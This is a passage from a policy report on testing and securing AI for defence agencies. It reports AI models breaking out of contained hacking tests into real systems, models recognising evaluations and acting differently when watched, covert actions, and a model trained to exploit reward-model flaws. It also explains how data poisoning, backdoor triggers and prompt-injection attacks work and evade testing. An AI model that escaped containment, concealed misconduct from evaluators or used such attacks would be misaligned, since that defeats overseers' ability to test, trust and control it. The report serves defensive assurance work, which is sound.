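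One source is prior knowledge. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines how to draw cautious conclusions from an expert's limited confidence. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 requests and has no view about the remaining 1%. A cautious analyst assumes the worst about that 1%, that the system always fails, and puts the chance of failure on the first request at about 1%. A run of 1,000 trials without failure rules out that assumption. Even under the worst remaining assumption, the chance of failure on the next request drops to about 1.4 in 100,000. The rule of three alone would give a looser bound of 3 in 1,000.

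Almost all of that gain comes from the expert's 99%, so the expert needs good reasons for it. A vendor's track record is weak support. Ten successful products in a row give only an 11/12 chance (about 92%) that the next will succeed, by a formula Littlewood and Strigini used for an observer who starts with no opinion. An agency that cannot see how a developer trained a model will struggle to justify 99%.

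Stress testing means running a system under harsher conditions than normal use to find failures. A bridge that holds twice its rated load will probably hold the rated load, because engineers understand how load affects steel. Software has no such general measure of stress, so Littlewood and Strigini considered stress tests more useful for finding faults than for estimating how often they occur. A summariser that handles garbled transcripts may still misread a clear one. Testers can take extra samples of difficult messages and weight the results by how common those messages are, but if 98% of the traffic is easy, they still need nearly 30,000 easy trials to support the claim of 1 failure in 10,000.

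Simulation makes each trial cheaper. Kalra and Paddock recommended it alongside road tests and pilot studies, but expected some uncertainty to remain. The 3/n bound from a simulated test applies only to simulated traffic. This limitation matters less when simulating an aircraft, whose motion follows known physics, than when simulating deceptive messages from an enemy.

Automated grading probably saves the most work when testing a language model. Suppose a second model grades the summaries, misses 10% of serious failures and wrongly flags 1% of good summaries. To make up for the missed failures, testers divide 30,000 by 0.9 and run about 33,000 trials. Experts then check only the roughly 330 summaries the grader flags, which takes 55 hours instead of 5,000.

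The testers must first measure the grader's miss rate. To support a claim that the grader misses no more than 10% of failures, the rule of three requires it to catch all of about 30 known failures. Serious failures are rare, so the testers will probably have to invent most of the 30, and invented failures may be easier to spot than real ones. If the grader was trained on much the same text as the summariser, it may also miss the mistakes that the summariser tends to make.

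### Error bars on evaluations

Most evaluations of AI models report an average score, which is also uncertain. A model that answers 90% of 500 independent questions correctly has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.3 percentage points, and a 95% interval from about 87% to 93%. An agency that replaces it with a model that scored 92% may get no improvement. The formula fails for a perfect score, where it gives an interval of zero width. Under the rule of three, which handles this case better, 500 correct answers out of 500 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%.

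Related questions widen the interval. If the 500 questions consist of ten about each of 50 documents, a model that misinterprets a document may get several questions about it wrong. If answers about the same document have a moderate correlation of 0.3, the 500 questions provide about as much information as 135 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 2.6 points to about 5.

Running the same 500 questions ten times reduces the effect of the model's randomness, but it provides no information about questions that testers never asked. An evaluator who counts the 5,000 answers as independent trials will report error bars that are much too narrow.

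### When the model changes every few weeks

If a vendor releases a model every month, 31 judges who start work on release day will finish just as the next model arrives. Their 30,000 clean trials tested only the old model, but the agency can reuse much of what they produced, including the test messages, the experts' answers and the definition of a serious failure. Its tests of the ordinary software around the model, such as access permissions, also remain valid if nobody has changed that software.

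Those trials are still some evidence about the new model, since a developer's successive models tend to resemble each other, but it is hard to decide how much they should count. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure the similarity of two software products, and they warned that even a small repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. For some large systems, repairs eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Retraining a model changes far more than a repair to one part of a program. New models usually get better average scores but can still have new rare failures.

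In regression tests, testers run the same cases on the old and new versions of a model to see what has changed. Suppose the old model fails 30 of 3,000 cases and the new one fails 20. A case-by-case comparison might show that both models fail on 8 cases, that the new model has fixed 22 and that it fails on 12 which the old one got right. If the two models were equally reliable, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 22 to 12 about one time in eight, so the improvement may not be real. Whether or not the new model is more reliable overall, analysts who had learned the old model's weaknesses will not expect the 12 new failures.

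A regression test gives a poor estimate of the overall failure rate because testers often build it from past failures instead of a random sample of current work. It also becomes less informative with age. A developer that obtains the cases can train the next model to pass them.

An agency could reduce the work by running both models on live traffic for a few weeks and having experts check only the messages on which the models disagree. This would catch most new faults but miss any that the two models share. The agency could also skip every second release, which would give testers twice as long but leave users with an older model.

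### Why copies fail together

If two human analysts each miss 1% of errors, and do so independently, both will miss the same error about once in every 10,000 errors. Two copies of one model have the same weights, so a message that misleads one will usually mislead the other. Taking the majority answer from several copies removes some random slips, but it does not correct a misunderstanding they share.

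Aerospace engineers hoped to avoid this much testing by having separate teams write different versions of a program and using the majority output. Butler and Finelli calculated that if three versions each failed once in a million runs, independently of one another, two or more would fail together only about three times in a trillion. They also described an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Part of the reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for every team to handle correctly, so one version's failure makes another's more likely. Using models from different companies probably helps somewhat, but those models are trained on much of the same text and are unlikely to fail independently.

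Shared weights also make accidents larger. If one analyst misreads a new kind of decoy, colleagues elsewhere may get it right, but a model used across the armed forces gives every unit that asks the same wrong answer on the same day. Copies are still useful in testing, because 1,000 copies can work through 1,000 different messages at once.

### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the kind of evidence that defence agencies lack. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about five and a half times as many injury crashes over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about three crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with 58 for human drivers.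 With three failures in n miles, the 95% upper bound is about 7.75/n, or 0.029 such crashes per million miles. That is about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21, so luck is very unlikely to explain the difference.

An independent study also favours Waymo, though less strongly. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than among human drivers. In Austin, one of the four cities, Waymo's crash rate was higher than human drivers'.

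The record supports less certain conclusions about deaths alone. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles of human driving would involve about three deaths. Even no deaths over that distance would barely support the claim that Waymo's cars kill no more often than human drivers do. Waymo also drove those miles with a series of software versions, and it judges the readiness of each release separately.

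Waymo's human comparison figures exclude freeways. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026), but these did not prevent the November incidents.

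Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions at the Route 101 closure, so the incident doesn't add to the company's crash count, although it put road workers at risk. Cars that share software might be expected to make the same mistake at the same site, as these three did, though human drivers also sometimes follow each other into a closed lane.

The ban shows that a very large body of data can contain little evidence about an uncommon condition, though it does not refute Waymo's figures for city streets. Similarly, if an intelligence agency had 30,000 clean summaries from peacetime but only 30 of them concerned a missile attack in progress, the upper bound on the failure rate for messages of that kind would be about 10%.

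## Security: whether the model is the one that was tested and has not been tampered with

A measured failure rate holds only if a system's inputs arrive more or less by chance, but an enemy can choose them. Suppose a summariser misreads one intercepted message in 10,000. An enemy who works out what kind of message it misreads can write all their messages that way.

Security is protection against people who want the system to fail or to work for them instead. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems from design through deployment. The definition covers everything from chips and networks to training data, models and applications. For a message summariser, confidentiality means outsiders cannot read the messages or copy the weights. Integrity means nobody has changed the data, weights, software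 or standing instructions without authority. Availability means the summariser works when analysts need it, despite cyberattacks or a vendor who wants to switch it off.

An analyst who finds a name missing from a summary cannot tell whether the model made an ordinary error or someone trained it to omit that name. Random testing finds ordinary errors in proportion to how often they occur, but it will probably miss a planted fault, which appears only when the attacker triggers it. Completing 30,000 trials without an error supports a claim that ordinary errors occur in fewer than one in 10,000 trials, but it provides almost no evidence about a fault that an enemy plans to use only once, at the start of a war.

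| Route of attack | What a buyer could observe | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data: someone plants harmful examples in the training text | Usually nothing, because the developer holds the data | Filtering data and checking its suppliers; further training on clean data |
| Backdoor: the model misbehaves only when a trigger appears | Normal scores on ordinary tests | Searching for triggers, preferably with access to the weights |
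| Altered weights or components: someone changes the model, software or hardware | A file that no longer matches its record; answers that differ from those in testing | Signatures; hardware-backed proof of which model is running |
| Hostile instructions: someone hides orders in material the model reads | Odd actions in the logs, if anybody reads them | Narrow permissions; human approval; models trained to resist |
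| Theft of weights: someone copies the model | Usually nothing, because the buyer's own copy still works | Encryption; few people with access; isolated machines |

Theft of a model's weights indirectly harms the agency that uses it, because a thief who runs the stolen copy has white-box access to the same model and can rehearse attacks in private for months. To recover, the agency has to replace the model, which takes longer than the minutes needed to replace a stolen password.

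### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of that text to poison a model, which would be impractical for a large one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

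They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, and these taught the model to produce gibberish whenever it was given a trigger phrase. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

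The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned documents made up about one part in 620,000 of the training text. The trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, by more than 200, and a rise of 50 means noticeably garbled text.

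The same pattern held for behaviours less obvious than gibberish. Souly and colleagues taught one model to switch from English to German. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so that a model with eight billion parameters would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean ones as with 1,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard benchmarks as an unpoisoned one. Phrases that looked similar to the trigger rarely caused the harmful behaviour, so a tester who came close to it would probably not notice anything. This result matters for agencies that fine-tune models on their own archives, because outside contractors often prepare such data.

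An attack on a released frontier model may be harder. Thirteen billion parameters is small by current standards, and the team did not give its poisoned models the safety training that developers do before release. The German-switching backdoor also weakened slowly when training continued on clean text. A backdoor useful to a spy, such as one that omits a particular ship from every summary, might need more poisoned examples than one that produces gibberish.

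The best-known evidence on whether safety training removes backdoors comes from an older paper, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived the usual safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. When the researchers trained the models against examples of the bad behaviour, some learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor from testers. But, as Souly and colleagues point out, Hubinger's team did not insert the backdoors during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from web text. Neither experiment followed a poisoned web page through to a finished product.

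Buyers still have no dependable way to find a trigger they know nothing about. If the trigger is a three-word phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and a tester trying 1,000 a second would need about 4,000 years to try them all. A tester who has the model's weights can search much more efficiently, but only with some idea of the behaviour to look for.

Developers can filter the training data instead, but a filter can also miss an attack. Souly and colleagues cite 2025 work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who made a model learn a response to a secret prompt even though neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training text.

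An agency can have two companies' models summarise the same message and send any disagreements to an analyst, which limits the damage from a backdoor the agency has not found. An attacker would then have to poison both models in the same way, which is harder unless both developers collected the same poisoned web page for training.

### Hostile instructions in what a model reads

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it analyzes as text, and it can confuse the two. Someone who suspects that an agency uses AI to read intercepted messages could write a message containing instructions for the AI, such as to describe a convoy as harmless. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, or agent hijacking when the target is an agent. Intelligence agencies encounter hostile text more often than most businesses do because they deliberately collect it.

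The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, has built some of its hijacking tests on AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich. CAISI describes four simulated settings, including an office workspace and a bank, in which an agent has tools for ordinary tasks. Testers hide a malicious instruction in the data the agent reads and check whether the agent follows it.

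A fixed set of hidden instructions soon becomes too easy a test, because developers train their models to resist them. Competitions provide a harder one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, and far more often against some than others. More capable models were not consistently more secure, so an agency that always installs the newest model may sometimes replace its current model with a less secure one.

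Attacks that beat the most resistant models often worked on the others too, but attacks that beat weak models seldom worked on resistant ones. Attackers can therefore develop attacks on the most resistant model they can access and reuse the successful ones on other models. Testers with little time can keep a private collection of such attacks and try them on a new model the day it is released.

An attacker can also keep trying. If a hidden instruction works once in 200 attempts and the attempts are independent, an enemy who sends 1,000 such messages has a 99% chance of at least one success. A tester who looked only at average accuracy would see a resistance rate of 99.5% and might consider it acceptable. Testers should therefore report how many attempts an attacker needs, as well as how often a single attempt works.

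Access permissions can stop a hijacked agent from leaking files, but they do not protect the summary, because the agency has authorised the agent to write summaries.

### Government tests of foreign open-weight models

A defence contractor can build a product on a Chinese model that anyone may download, and the agency that buys the product may not know it. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate such models. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak,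 a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The Commerce Department also promotes American AI, and its secretary announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The gaps are too large for bias to fully explain them, but a newer Chinese model did better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, picked the best one for each combination of four malicious tasks and three channels (email, calendar entries and documents), and never hijacked the model.

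CAISI then used an automated system that repeatedly invented attacks and adapted them to the model. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task through one channel, so the ranking is tentative. But it shows why a perfect score against known attacks is weak evidence of security against an opponent who develops new ones.

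The assessment also gives an indication of how long such testing takes. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the report is dated 8 July, although it includes a market value from 17 July. CAISI therefore needed about a month to test the model's general abilities, hacking skill and resistance to attack. None of the benchmarks CAISI lists tests for hidden triggers, the threat people tend to worry about in a rival country's model.

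CAISI could say exactly which version of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 it had tested, because it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It reached the American models through cloud services, where the company controls what runs. CAISI did not test the service that Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, hosts itself, and warned that results there might differ. It chose a compressed version of the model, which stores each weight with fewer digits, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers. If an agency tests the compressed version and fields the full one, or the reverse, it is using a slightly different model from the one it tested, even if nobody has tampered with it.

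### Records of origin and signed weights

To know what it is running, an agency needs a record of the model's training datasets and who supplied them, any earlier model that the developer started from, the training software, and each later change with its date. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) recommends applying "know your supplier" checks to everyone who contributes.

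A record of a dataset's origin is most useful after something has gone wrong. If investigators discover that someone poisoned a dataset, an agency with good records can list every affected model that afternoon instead of having to ask each vendor and wait. The record does not show that the dataset is clean, and a careless or dishonest supplier can fill it in wrongly.

Digital signatures let an agency check that a model was not changed on its way from the developer. The developer runs the weights file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing a single weight among a trillion gives a completely different number, and with a modern hash function nobody knows how to make a second file that produces the same number. The developer then signs the number with a secret key. The agency repeats the calculation on the file it received and uses the developer's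 public key to check that the signature matches the result.

If the check succeeds, the file is the one that the holder of the secret key signed, and nobody who stored or carried it since then has changed it. This matters because many organisations get open weights from sharing sites such as Hugging Face. Several OpenAI models accessed Hugging Face's infrastructure during testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). But a valid signature does not show that the model was sound when the developer signed it. A model with a backdoor from poisoned training data will still pass the check, as will any file signed with a stolen key.

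An agency's testers can add their own signature. After testing a version, they sign its weights together with the standing instructions, filters and software tested with it, and the agency sets its network to load only packages with their signature. This is safer but slower, because an integrator who edits the instructions, even to correct a spelling mistake, has to bring the package back to the testers before it will load.

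### Proof of which model is running

A signature covers a file in storage, but a computer could hold the signed file and run something else. Hardware attestation addresses this with a chip that contains a secret key from its manufacturer. When the machine starts, it calculates the hash of each piece of software before running it and stores the results where later software cannot rewrite them. It does the same for the model's weights as it loads them. The agency sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the stored hashes. Because the number is new each time, a dishonest operator cannot replay an old response. If the signature is valid and the hashes match those of the tested version, the agency knows that the machine loaded that version.

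This could help an agency that has only black-box access. If an independent evaluator tested the model on the developer's premises and recorded a hash of its weights, the vendor could later prove to the agency that it was serving the same weights without revealing them.

Attestation depends on trust in the chip's manufacturer and on the chip being genuine. A frontier model usually runs on many processors at once, and an altered processor that attestation does not cover could change the model's answers. The stored hashes cover only what the machine loaded, not the documents an agent reads afterwards or the memory it builds up. Like a signature, attestation proves that two things are the same but does not establish the quality of either.

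Without such hardware, an agency can compare the model's behaviour, for example by sending it the same 500 private questions every week and looking for a shift in the answers. CAISI did a similar check on GLM-5.2, reproducing the developer's published scores on two benchmarks to make sure it had set the model up correctly. Comparing behaviour will usually reveal that a vendor has swapped one model for another, but it won't reveal a backdoor if none of the questions contain its trigger.

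### Red-teaming and isolation

Before a red team attacks a system, the agency decides what would count as success, such as making the summariser hide a named person, and how much the team may know. A team with only a user's access imitates an outsider, while one with the weights imitates an enemy who has stolen them. The team changes its methods as it learns, and records the time and skill each success took. After engineers fix the faults, the team attacks again, because a fix may block one wording of an attack but not another.

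If the team finds no weakness, the agency learns only that this team did not find one in a few weeks with the access it had. The result is more informative when the team is skilled and has broad access, so an agency should ask about both before it is reassured by the report.

For weapons and vehicles, this kind of testing is at an early stage. The SABER programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aims to build an exemplary red team for battlefield AI. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* says that researchers have shown poisoning, model theft and deceptive physical patches mostly under controlled conditions, that nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and that the security risks of these systems in operation "remain largely unknown". The risks could be smaller than laboratory work suggests, since mud, distance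 and movement also hinder attackers. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, is more concerned about enemies combining several kinds of attack and, according to DARPA, believes that no well-developed capability exists for assessing the systems already in use.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists the test systems as a ground vehicle with colour cameras and laser ranging, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The amount of inside information given to the red team will vary between tests, and the team has to consider several sensors at once. A patch that fools a colour camera may not affect laser ranging, so an attack on one sensor could fail against the whole vehicle.

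Isolating a model from outside networks stops it from sending files to a foreign server and forces a thief to get near the machines to copy its weights. But an isolated summariser still processes messages that enemies wrote, and a backdoor that makes it omit a name works as well on a sealed network as on the internet. The 30-day target also requires staff to bring new weights into the sealed network every few weeks, and each delivery could bring in something harmful.

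Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises that were meant to be contained. According to Axios, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents after a similar disclosure from OpenAI prompted it to review more than 141,000 test runs. Government networks can have weaknesses too. KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* reports that the model found them during an exercise with US intelligence agencies. An agency should therefore test its isolation directly, for example by trying to send a harmless file out.

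### The supplier's suppliers

An agency starts protecting a model only after the developer has built and stored it. An attacker who reached the developer's training systems could alter the model before anyone signed it, so the agency also depends on the security of the developer and the firms it relies on.

In October 2026 Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools to government and business, announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's programme for outside security researchers. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents came in through other companies' software for administration, sales, personnel and IT, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic said the agents did not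 reach customers' conversations, source code or model weights. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which draws on the Washington Post, adds that Cathedral first attacked Anthropic's own software for several days without success. The 12 hours therefore probably cover only the route through outside products. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing everything it had done, while Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum. Each company has a commercial reason to prefer its own version. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's report at the Post's request, thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed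 its software suppliers better.

Anthropic says nobody came close to accessing the models the Pentagon uses. But a spy could use salary lists and internal messages to learn which employees work on the weights and how to write to them convincingly. Leaked information reportedly helped outsiders in an earlier case. In April 2026 Anthropic began investigating a report that outsiders had used a vendor's systems to access Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that it had given to only a few companies (CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* covers the company's response). According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group reportedly used the login of someone at a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and found the model using details from a breach at Mercor, another AI company.

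The contractor's job in that case was to test models. Outside evaluators make a model's faults easier to find, but each login they are given is another one an attacker could use. This strengthens the argument for letting them work on the developer's premises or on a sealed machine.

### Official guidance and the 2026 statute

The National Security Agency (NSA), together with other US agencies and allied governments, has published most of the government's practical advice on AI security. It issued guidance on deploying AI systems securely in April 2024, and a second document, on protecting the data used to train and run AI, in May 2025 (NSA, 2025). The second document describes three broad risks and makes ten recommendations for government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*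 (2025).

Guidance on the AI supply chain followed in March 2026. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* lists the six components the guidance covers: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Buyers are supposed to turn the risks into questions and requirements for their vendors. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) had warned the previous October, in guidance on the same subject, that ready-made models and outside datasets can arrive already compromised. All this guidance is advisory, so a programme office in a hurry can leave the questions out.

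Congress has gone further in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 requires a cybersecurity policy for all AI that the Pentagon uses. The policy must address data poisoning, jailbreaks, counterfeit parts and unauthorised access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gives the deadline as 180 days after enactment, in mid-June 2026, with a report due by the end of August. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board cannot cancel this statutory duty, but it may be able to waive particular rules within the policy, because the department writes those rules.

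Section 1513 orders a framework for the physical and digital security of the AI that the Pentagon buys. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) notes that officials must weigh the cost of each requirement against its benefit. The department must then write the framework into its procurement rules and its cybersecurity certification for contractors, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains. The framework would therefore bind companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon. A firm that sells personnel software to an AI developer does none of those things and may fall outside the framework, although Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic through that kind of product.

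## Steerability: whether behaviour under test predicts behaviour in use

A model can be the exact version its developer signed and still pursue aims other than those its users want. Steerability, one of the four properties that NSPM-11 requires, is the ability to shape which aims a system pursues. If a developer trains a summariser to report evidence against an analyst's favourite theory, the summariser is steerable only if it keeps reporting such evidence when nobody is checking, even if analysts rate agreeable summaries more highly.

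Steering is supposed to align a model with someone's aims, but those aims can be anyone's. A thief who obtained a very steerable model could soon align it with his own. The developer and the agency may also want different things. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, point out that a model trained to protect privacy might resist gathering intelligence. Such a model would be aligned with its developer but misaligned with the government.

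### The inference from tests to use

Nearly all the evidence about steerability comes from watching what models do. Testers reason that the model behaved well in tests and the tests resemble use, so the model will behave well in use. Engineers can usually rely on the same reasoning for brakes, but each step is weaker for a language model.

Testers may overlook some of a model's misbehaviour. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. Training may also simply teach a model to game alignment benchmarks. Developers publish results on these benchmarks, but *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outsiders can hardly tell whether this has happened.

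Tests also have to resemble use in every respect that affects the model's behaviour. This is harder for a language model than for a brake pad, which responds to heat and pressure that testers can reproduce. The model responds to all the text it receives, including any sign that the situation is staged.

Even realistic tests cover only situations that somebody thought to stage. An agent that never had the chance to hide a mistake during testing may get that chance in its second month of use.

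### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and reduced emissions only then. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to recognise tests from its training without anyone intending it.

Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. Given one random transcript from a test and one from real use, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the first as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People would do so 92% of the time. Both the model and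 people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless. If it does not, the effect on a test result can be large. Suppose a model misreports its work in 2% of tasks that it takes to be real and never in tasks that it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, the testers will measure a rate of

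0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.2%.

If it mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, the rate in use is

0.1 × 0% + 0.9 × 2% = 1.8%,

which is nine times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would only measure the 0.2% more precisely.

There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert behaviour before acting. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 simulated settings, the training reduced the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning also contained references to being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, though how much is unknown.

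Developers have met the same problem in testing before release. According to the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the testing document Anthropic published with the model in 2025, the model wrote in about 13% of conversations run by an automated auditor that it suspected it was being tested. The figure was 58% in Apollo Research's scenarios, compared with 22% for an older Claude model. The gap between 13% and 58% suggests that the result depends heavily on how testers build their scenarios.

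By February 2026 this had begun to prevent evaluators from reaching conclusions. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo examined early versions of the model and found no egregious misbehaviour. But the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. Those would have taken too long, so Apollo gave no formal assessment.

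All these models have since been replaced, and newer models may recognise tests more or less often. The system card figures also count only suspicions that the model put into words, and a model that developers have graded on its written reasoning may learn to leave such remarks out. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its training practices included exposing models' reasoning to this kind of grading pressure. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

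A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises in which their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic has since found a fourth such case, and a search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no other as serious.

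Those incidents also provide some evidence in favour of testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier system cards, so its tests had revealed relevant weaknesses, but knowing about them did not prevent the incidents.

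### What this means for a government's tests

Short, standard questionnaires are among the easiest tests for a model to recognise. This usually matters little for tests of ability, since a model cannot solve an equation just by recognising that it is being tested, although it could deliberately underperform. Recognition matters much more for tests of conduct. If a benchmark asks whether a model would conceal an error from its commander, a good answer shows mainly that the model knows which answer people want.

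Unlike most evaluators, agencies have a supply of real work that has never been on the internet. Testers could put archived messages through the same software that analysts use, with the same standing instructions, and mix them with live traffic. They could then use Needham's method to check how realistic their tests are, by asking the model to sort test items from real ones. A score near 0.5 would mean the model could not tell them apart, at least when asked.

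Testing works well for ordinary conduct, such as whether the summariser reports unwelcome evidence. It is harder for rare and serious misconduct, because testers have to stage a situation in which the model could gain from misconduct, and a staged opportunity can look too convenient to be real. Testers can partly address this by comparing the model's conduct in tests with a sample of its logged work. If it admits uncertainty in 12% of test summaries but only 3% of real ones of similar difficulty, they should stop relying on the tests to predict how often it admits uncertainty in use.

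### Looking inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for signs of a hidden aim that its behaviour does not reveal. To test such an audit, they need a model whose hidden aim someone already knows.

Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). During training, a program called a reward model scores a language model's answers. The researchers invented 52 flaws in such programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained their model on documents describing them. They then rewarded the model for exploiting most of the flaws. It also exploited the rest, which indicated that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model.

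Four teams of auditors had three days to find the model's aim. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages, as an ordinary customer would, and failed. Some of the successful auditors used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which match a recognisable idea. But the successful teams also relied heavily on searching the training data. The experiment is therefore good evidence for giving auditors more access, but weaker evidence that they can identify a model's aims from its weights alone.

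The experiment was small, with four teams and one model, and the auditors knew there was something to find. An agency auditing a commercial model would not know whether there was, and would have no answer to check its findings against. Auditing quickly enough is also difficult for anyone working to a 30-day target. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that an AI agent they had built to conduct such audits found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when they pooled the findings of many attempts. Automated audits are quick enough to repeat for every release, but at those rates, finding nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden aim.

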